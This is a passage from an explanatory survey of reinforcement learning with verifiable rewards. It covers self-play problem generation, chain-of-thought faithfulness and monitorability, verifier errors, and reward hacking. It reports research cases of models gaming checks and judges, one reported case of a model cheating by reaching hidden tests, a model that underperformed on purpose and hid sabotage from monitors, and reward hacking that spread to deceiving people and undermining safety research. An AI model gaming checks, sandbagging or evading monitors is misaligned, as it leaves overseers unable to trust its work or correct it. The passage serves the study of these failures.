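$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \cdot R_{\text{guide}},$$

so a difficult but ugly theorem earns little. $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$, except that it is zero for theorems the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of the batch.

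This is probably the strongest self-play result of 2026. Within 80 rounds, the method had proved more of the theorems than the estimated limit for ordinary reinforcement learning, and its own estimated limit was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. That comparison favors the small model, which trained on these theorems and had up to 1,600 attempts at each. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer, and it shows that the extra problems helped.

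The proposer's training mattered more here than in Absolute Zero's shorter runs. When Bailey and colleagues froze the proposer, the solver soon learned all it could from the proposer's problems. People still supplied the direction. Most of the target theorems came from human mathematics, and the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after reading generated problems and noting their flaws. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to fix the proposer's reward by basing it on how a task changes the solver instead of how often the solver fails.

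A stronger model can also write whole families of problems. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs that generate puzzles at five levels of difficulty and check the answers. One program generates grids of numbers, and the task is to find the path from corner to corner with the lowest total. A short algorithm can solve this, but it is hard for a model reasoning in text. The team discarded programs whose puzzles didn't get harder from level to level. Starting from about 100 topics, they ended up with 418 usable programs and 16,000 training puzzles.

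| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After training on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

Using more programs, with the same total number of puzzles, gave better results. So did checking answers with code instead of comparing them with solutions the model had written. A different model wrote the puzzles once and didn't adjust them as the learner improved, so this isn't self-play. But the results show that a model can provide useful problems even when it can't reliably solve them, as long as it can write a program to check the answers.

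### Answers that nothing checks

Without an outside check, a model can reward itself for agreeing with itself. Suppose it sets the AIME problem and rewards each chain by the fraction of chains that give the same answer. If 12 of 16 chains drop the factor of 4 and answer 100, each earns 12/16, while the four that answer 25 earn 4/16. Training then makes 100 more common until every chain gives that answer. The advantages are then all zero, so nothing corrects the mistake.

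Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested this on exercises in predicting a program's output. They varied the solver's reward and whether a filter removed programs that failed to run or gave different outputs on two runs. They used Python and a small artificial language whose programs always return one whole number. In each row below, the proposer's reward uses the same kind of information as the solver's:

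| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Matching the true output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement with its other answers | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Matching the true output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Agreement with its other answers | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. Without the filter, the Python runs failed even when the reward was based on the true output, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers. The small language doesn't allow such programs, so rewarding correct answers there kept accuracy near its starting level.

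Basing the proposer's reward on true outputs doesn't solve the problem either. With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the model collapsed faster under this scheme. Pu and colleagues think that the resulting clean, well-structured programs made it easier for the answers to converge. That doesn't explain why clean programs did no harm when the filter was on.

A developer who watches only test scores may also notice the damage late. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on a mixed set of tests didn't fall until the filter let through a much larger share.

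Pu and colleagues found that even stable runs with a strict filter stopped improving, because the proposer could write only a limited number of new kinds of problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a similar loss of variety in conversations between copies of a model, which drift towards the same few patterns whatever the topic. Fresh material, which is again largely human text, seems to help. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero's gains reached a plateau, while PasoDoble, which bases its problems on a store of pretraining knowledge, continued to improve beyond it.

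### Simple games that defeat AlphaZero

AlphaZero's method can fail even with a well-matched opponent and perfect rules. In Nim, for example, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple rule gives the best move. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move can force a win if any column has an odd number of ones, by making every column even. Heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are 011, 101 and 111, so only the last column is odd, and taking one counter from any heap wins.

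Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It learned to play on small boards but couldn't handle ten or more heaps, and on large boards its network judged positions no better than chance. Zhou and Riis attribute this to parity, whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. If one heap is hidden, it may be impossible to tell from the others who is winning. In chess, part of a position usually gives some indication, so a half-trained network can guide the search and learn from the result, a process that may never start in Nim.

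*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero with perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid. AlphaZero found a best move 78.5% of the time in Connect Four and 47.4% on a 10 × 11 Chomp board, counting only positions where a best move was defined. It made mistakes in all 60 games of each test. When the researchers added a perfect solver's best moves to the training, it played all 60 games on that Chomp board without a mistake, but its rate in Connect Four rose only to 84.9%. The Chomp network could therefore represent much better play than it had learned from self-play, so the limits of neural networks can't fully explain its earlier mistakes in Chomp.

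If both players have the same blind spot, they may fail to exploit each other's mistakes. A reasoning model that sets its own problems has a similar weakness. It may seldom propose a problem that needs an idea it lacks, and if it does, Absolute Zero's formula gives the proposer no reward, because the solver never succeeds. Pretraining offers some protection that AlphaZero didn't have. A language model may have read the rule for Nim and could apply it by writing a short program, without having to discover it through play.

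## Does rewarding correct answers make the written reasoning sound and readable?

One problem from the hardest level of MATH asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$. The region is a square standing on one corner, with diagonals of length 3, so its area is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 3 = 4.5$. A small model trained with RLVR also answered 4.5, but its chain of thought described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region. The model used a base of 6, twice the diagonal, and a height of 1.5, half the diagonal. The errors cancelled out, so the chain earned the full reward.

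Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They studied two other ways a rewarded chain can mislead a reader. The model may have settled on its answer before it wrote the chain, or the chain may be too vague to check.

### Does the answer depend on the chain?

To test whether a model uses its chain, Yu and colleagues cut the chain off after each token and made the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after the full chain of $T$ tokens. The Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

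$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart the two probabilities are. In bits, it ranges from 0, when they are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose a model gives the answer 25 a probability of 0.1 during the first four fifths of a chain and 0.9 after that. The divergence is 0.53 bits for the first four fifths and zero for the rest, so the CIR is 0.42. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, the CIR is zero, because the chain didn't change the probability.

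The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. The software deletes the answer from the chain, and GPT-4o mini then follows the chain twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. A chain that contains only a plan usually scores 0, because GPT-4o mini can't get an answer from it without the question.

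Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. Anyone who followed the triangle chain would also get 4.5. RLVR on the hardest MATH problems raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues present the triangle chain as an example of the longer, clearer chains that resulted.

A low CIR can also be misleading. If the model in the example above reached 25 a fifth of the way through its chain and spent the rest checking, its CIR would be only 0.11, even though it needed the chain to find the answer. This matters most for models like R1, which check their work at length. The chains in these experiments were limited to 1,024 tokens.

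The results were worse outside mathematics competitions. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, such as sorting words, rotating grids of numbers and solving small sudokus. CIR fell on 19 of the 40, and 18 ended with a CIR below 0.1. SR fell on 17. Reasoning that started out vague or irrelevant seldom improved.

This is probably because the model could solve many of these puzzles without writing anything down. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to give only an answer. On the puzzles where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the copies that wrote chains. On the other puzzles, the copies that wrote chains were 18 points more accurate.

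In one extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. Its prompt used the placeholder "reasoning process here" to show where the reasoning should go. By the end of training, the model was copying those three words instead of writing any reasoning.

Wen and colleagues argue that an outcome reward favours sound reasoning, assuming that sound chains lead to correct answers more often than flawed ones. If the chain has no effect on the answer, both kinds succeed equally often and GRPO favours neither. CIR and SR reliably increased only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on most puzzles with smaller gains.

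Larger models may do better. When Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, more of the puzzles ended with a higher SR, though some still had a CIR close to zero.

### Making the model use its chain

A few worked examples before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yu and colleagues chose eight puzzles on which CIR and SR had fallen close to zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning but not on the final answers, then applied RLVR as before. These are approximate values at the end of training:

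| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. The examples seem to have shown the model an approach it rarely tried on its own, which RLVR could then reinforce because it led to more correct answers. In this experiment, imitating examples first made the reinforcement learning more effective and the reasoning easier to read.

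The researchers also tried adding CIR or SR directly to the reward, without any worked examples:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \quad\text{or}\quad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 1, rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. But the extra rewards didn't help on puzzles the model almost never solved, because these rewards contain no information about how to solve the puzzles.

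A model could raise its SR simply by copying the question into the chain. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the chains after removing any paraphrase of the question, and most of the improvement remained. They didn't run a similar test for CIR, which a model could perhaps raise by delaying its answer until the last line.

### Why rewarded text can become hard to read

Imitation training keeps text readable because the text it copies is mostly readable. People rarely switch languages in the middle of a sentence, so any probability a model gives to switching takes probability away from the word the writer used, which raises the cross-entropy. An outcome reward doesn't penalize switching, so a jumble of notes that ends in the correct answer scores as well as clear English that ends in the same answer.

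Rewarding only correct answers doesn't by itself make chains unreadable. If clear and unclear chains succeed equally often, the average update favours neither. But even a small advantage for unclear chains can add up over thousands of updates. Suppose 98% of a model's chains are in English and half of them succeed, while the other 2% mix English with Chinese and succeed 55% of the time. The expected reward is then highest when every chain mixes the two languages. A KL penalty would counter this shift, because the reference model gives mixed text a low probability, but R1-Zero's penalty was very small.

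R1-Zero did mix English and Chinese, and DeepSeek suggests that this was because its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward equal to the share of words in the intended language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

If the mixed chains in the example are 70% English, their average total reward is 0.55 + 0.70 = 1.25, while the English chains average 0.50 + 1 = 1.50. Training would now favour English, and accuracy would be five percentage points lower. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward used in practice caused a "slight degradation" in performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer readable chains.

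GRPO can also turn small differences in language into full-sized updates. Suppose all eight chains for a problem are correct, four are entirely in English and four are 98% English. An outcome reward alone would give every chain an advantage of zero. Once the language reward is added, dividing by the standard deviation gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the update depends entirely on language. This may partly explain the lost performance.

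DeepSeek also relied on imitation to make R1 readable. When it collected R1's 600,000 reasoning examples for SFT, it removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. R1 may still reason in English when the user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

There is little evidence about later models. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* quoted a chain of thought from an OpenAI model that left out common words such as "the" and "is". It included the passage "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The commenter thought the model had learned to save space, and saw this as a possible step towards steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text.

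A single chain can't show a trend, and people write notes to themselves in a similar style. But pressure to save tokens can change how a model reasons. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, a tight token limit led the model to merge several steps into one. A reader who knows only the original steps would find the merged ones harder to check, even when they are valid.

### What the chain leaves out

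A model can write a clear, valid argument that leaves out how it got its answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. According to *TRACE* (2026), the written reasoning mentioned the hint in only a minority of these cases. Chen and colleagues also found that outcome-based reinforcement learning made models disclose hints more often at first, but the improvement levelled off long before disclosure became reliable.

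An outcome reward does not discourage a model from copying a hint and then writing a plausible derivation. If the hint is correct, the model gets the same reward as one that works the answer out.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes, a chain of thought doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The paper focuses on monitorability, or how well an observer can identify particular aspects of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. A chain of thought could leave out much of the calculation and still reveal that the model plans to deceive a user.

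Early results were encouraging by this standard. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A small model with a long chain could match a larger model with a short one and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation. Readers of the research noticed that, despite the average result, monitorability fell on some tasks where the model could manage with less reasoning and its chains got shorter during training. In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, chains similarly lost their role where the model didn't need them.

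OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography.

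Shorter chains of thought can't fully explain the decline in Astra's monitorability. According to the model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths".

The safety overview doesn't give a cause, so Astra is not clear evidence against outcome rewards. Astra's architecture is another possible cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped Transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers several times to allow more computation before each token. The experts Fortune spoke to mainly worried that other companies would take the design further, and didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

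In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues measured how several factors affect models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and to control what a chain contains. Pretraining to lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control over the chain.

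Imitation gives a model a readable style, but a model that has learned more from imitation can also do more without writing anything down. The study therefore makes it hard to treat imitation as the transparent method and reinforcement learning as the opaque one. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models improve, although they call both of their measures imperfect. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered the study, reports that in some tests the models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors.

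Developers can at least avoid rewarding a model for how its chain of thought looks. Penalising a model for the content of its chain of thought can make the chain less informative, because the model may stop writing down the penalised thought without changing its behaviour. OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. They recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

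OpenAI itself accidentally gave the language models that graded some of its recent training runs access to the chains of thought. Its analysis found no sign that this had made the chains harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees.

### Rewarding the steps

A process reward could catch the mistakes in the chain about the triangle. The best-known early test of this approach is in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to MATH problems, and the researchers used these labels to train a second model to predict whether each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.98, the score is about 0.82.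 If two of those probabilities drop to 0.1, the score is below 0.01, whatever the final answer.

The researchers used these scores to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. This gave the right answer on 78% of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained only on final answers. They didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment didn't show how that model would adapt to its grader.

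DeepSeek used fixed rules for R1-Zero because it expected the model to learn to exploit a trained reward model. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would also have taken more computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek also found scoring individual steps impractical, because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and harder still to label millions of them reliably.

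DeepSeek used a model as a judge to select some of R1's SFT examples. It gave the judge a reference answer and told it to accept a response only if both the reasoning and the conclusion agreed with that answer. Such a filter is harder to exploit than a reward, because the model that wrote the examples isn't being trained to pass it.

Researchers returned to grading the reasoning itself when they used reinforcement learning to train models to write proofs. A proof often has no final number to compare, and a single false step invalidates it. Lean can check formal proofs exactly, as it did for AlphaProof, but most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to find faults in such proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Another check tested whether the faults were real, so that the grader couldn't do well by inventing them. The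 reward for the model that wrote the proofs depended on the grader's score and on how accurately the model assessed its own work.

DeepSeek reported that the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students, when it could generate and check many proofs per problem. The grader was still a trained model, so DeepSeek's earlier objection applied to the grader too. DeepSeek responded by continuing to improve the grader on new proofs that were hard to judge, extra work it had wanted to avoid with R1-Zero.

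Process rewards also conflict with OpenAI's advice to hide the chain from graders. A grader that reads every step can reward sound reasoning, but it also encourages the model to write what the grader approves of. Yu and colleagues' SR reward has this problem because GPT-4o mini reads each chain. Their CIR reward partly avoids the problem because it depends only on how the model's own answer changes as the chain gets longer.

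Another way to avoid the conflict is to grade a separate piece of writing. DeepSeek did this with R1's helpfulness reward, which scored only the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning before it, though its harmlessness reward covered the chain as well. A developer could also require a complete proof after the chain and grade only the proof. The proof would then have to be sound and readable, while the chain could stay rough because the reward wouldn't depend on how it looked. A reader could trust the proof on its own merits, but still wouldn't know whether the model had found it in the way the chain suggests.

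## What does the model learn when the check can be passed without solving the task?

Training makes outputs that pass the check more likely, so a model can learn to pass it without solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose the task is to write a program that identifies leap years. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400. The verifier runs four tests: 1900 (no), 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). A general program applies both rules, while a lookup program answers yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year. Both programs pass all four tests and earn a reward of 1, even though the lookup program is wrong about 2028. If the model can see the tests, the lookup program may be easier to find, because it requires no knowledge of the leap-year rules.

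Say that a model starts by writing the general program 10% of the time, the lookup program 20% of the time and failing programs the rest of the time. The average push, calculated as in the example of the three methods, is +0.07 for the general program and +0.14 for the lookup program. Following these pushes in small steps leads to:

| Programs that pass | General program | Lookup program |
|---|---|---|
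| 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 77% | 17% | 60% |
| 93% | 13% | 80% |
| 99% | 6.5% | 92.5% |

At first, the lookup program and the general program both take probability from the programs that fail the tests. Later, the lookup program also takes probability from the general one, and the model ends up solving the task less often than before training. If the two programs' starting probabilities were swapped, the general program would end up ahead by the same margin. The result therefore depends on the model's starting probabilities as well as on the tests.

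Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for this. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer passes and $q$ the share of passing answers that are wrong, so the model is right with probability $p(1-q)$. With dots for rates of change, correctness falls while the reward rises when

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of passing answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass.

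Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone isn't enough to detect the problem, because with the same verifier, the prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether or not some of the passing answers are wrong. A KL penalty can't guarantee a fix either, because it contains no information about correctness. Somebody has to add that information, for example by trying the program on 2028. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell while the reward rose, and a correction based on audits of some answers reversed the fall.

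### How often the checks are wrong

Programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three common matchers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. More than 99% of the answers each matcher accepted were right, but the matchers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one difficult set of problems. A matcher may, for example, treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers. The matchers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

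A matcher's settings also affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which four configurations of common matchers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a rule that accepted off-by-one answers whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

Test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs. According to the same review, an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, for 28.5% of the tasks it tried, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests. A formal proof can also pass without solving the intended problem, because Lean can confirm that the proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement expresses that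 problem.

A language model used as a judge can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats these two error rates separately. *Checking the Checkers* gives that paper's figures for MATH-500, where a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

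### What the errors do to training

If the errors are random, training usually still works, only more slowly. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a wrong answer passes and $\rho^-$ the chance that a correct one fails. Correct answers then earn $1-\rho^-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

Subtracting the group average leaves only this difference for the model to learn from. It is 0.90 for the rule-based matcher above and 0.50 for the language model. Random errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it unless the two error rates add up to more than 1. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the formula doesn't predict.

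Real verifiers make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a model can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding one flaw at a time to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the true answer could always be computed.

When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Almost every chain then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off too low.

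Two other runs rewarded any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of reasoning that was mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", the model began writing code it could not run and inventing the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when false passes were very rare at the start, so a low error rate in an audit before training is weak evidence that the check is safe to use. The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger, meaning the feature of an answer that caused false passes, and on how much extra reward the trigger earned. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause collapse.

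False passes aren't always harmful, though. *Checking the Checkers* cites a training run that used the incomplete tests from MBPP, another set of programming problems. The flaws in the tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. False passes didn't become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the model found no reliable way to produce them.

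### Rewards from trained models

DeepSeek observed reward hacking when it used a trained reward model to score answers for helpfulness. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the helpfulness score rose over about 700 training steps while accuracy on competition programming problems fell. DeepSeek attributes this to biases in the reward model, and it used fixed rules for R1-Zero because of this kind of weakness.

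Training a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise correct answers that a rule-based matcher had rejected. It got better at this on a fixed set of answers, but when it was used as the judge in reinforcement learning, the reward shot up after about 450 steps while the true success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to output a single bracket or a long string of nonsense, which the judge accepted as correct. Without the fine-tuning, the same judge caused no such collapse and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over the matcher alone. A judge that gave its verdict without first writing any reasoning also avoided the collapse, perhaps because there was no intermediate text for a misleading answer to influence.

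### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

Medical advice has no single correct answer to match. For such tasks, developers in 2026 commonly use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular prompt, and have a language model judge whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

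Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides the criterion applies and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause of a symptom, 3 for saying when to seek urgent care, and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the cause, doesn't say when to seek urgent care, and recommends no unsafe dose earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They compared two training judges, the cheaper GPT-4o mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three leading models check the results. As training went on, they looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

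| Training judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training (medical, science) | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3%, 19.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8%, 5.5% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end, most of what the model was learning from the weaker judge was how to get credit it hadn't earned. This credit typically went to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, left the required claim unstated, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. The mix of mistakes was similar for both judges, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

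The stronger judge also produced a better model. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge scored 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving. The one trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A good judge can't correct a poor rubric, however. On 78.4% of prompts in *Checking the Checkers*, models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward the presence of something, so a longer answer has more chances to meet them. The rubric-free judges have their own biases, but the drop in factual accuracy is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

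*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus a bias and some noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias. The researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make such exploitation harder by ignoring a random part of the rubric at every step. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another. This reduces exploitation of individual criteria, but it doesn't help when the rubric is missing a criterion.

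### Cheating in strong models

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do and got three very different answers. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, for example by getting at information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

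| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It says the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, and discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post. The result shows that a strong model will exploit a check that is new to it in that form. Whether RLVR caused this is unknown, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the model before RLVR.

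Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing a coding check, where it deceived people, went along with harmful requests and tried to undermine safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but not reliably in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

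When the training prompt told the model that exploiting the check was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but largely stopped behaving badly elsewhere. The researchers think pretraining links cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the link. The experiment started with a model that already knew about the cheats, so it provides little evidence about how often a model would discover them unaided.

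### Does the model come to want the reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward hacking doesn't imply that a model wants a high score. The training software uses the reward, a number, to change the model's parameters. These changes strengthen the computations that led to the reward, whether they were sound arithmetic, a habit that happened to work or a plan to fool the checker.

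The mathematics of the policy gradient supports Turner. The reward only scales the update, and the model doesn't see it while writing its chain of thought. Training also can't make a thought about reward more likely if that thought never occurs. On Turner's account, a model could still come to value reward, but only if computations aimed at reward had helped it succeed.

The opposing argument is that varied training makes a model likely to learn a general strategy of working out what will score well and doing it. Ajeya Cotra made a version of this argument in *Without Specific Countermeasures* (2022). A developer may train a model on thousands of kinds of task, and each check will differ from the developer's intention in its own way. Learning a separate habit for each flaw would take a long time, but a model that learns the general strategy can exploit them all, including flaws it has never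 encountered.

Language models also learn about tests and graders in pretraining, so some chains will include reasoning about how the check works from the start. Suppose 1% of chains do this and pass 70% of the time, while the others pass 60% of the time. Each round of imitating only the successful chains multiplies the odds of the first kind by 7/6, so after 30 rounds they would make up about half of all chains. Turner describes this same process. The disagreement is about what it tends to produce in strong models.

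The small experiments mostly fit Turner's account, most clearly the "python" run. The model learned a whole pattern of behaviour that went with the word, including invented results, whereas a model that understood the check could have kept its arithmetic and just added the word. Models also tend to exploit the flaws that their existing habits lead them to, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked its reward even after imitating examples of hacking. Anthropic's result with permission to cheat also fits his account. The model passed the check by cheating both with and without permission, but it learned different things, so the reward alone didn't determine what it came to aim for.

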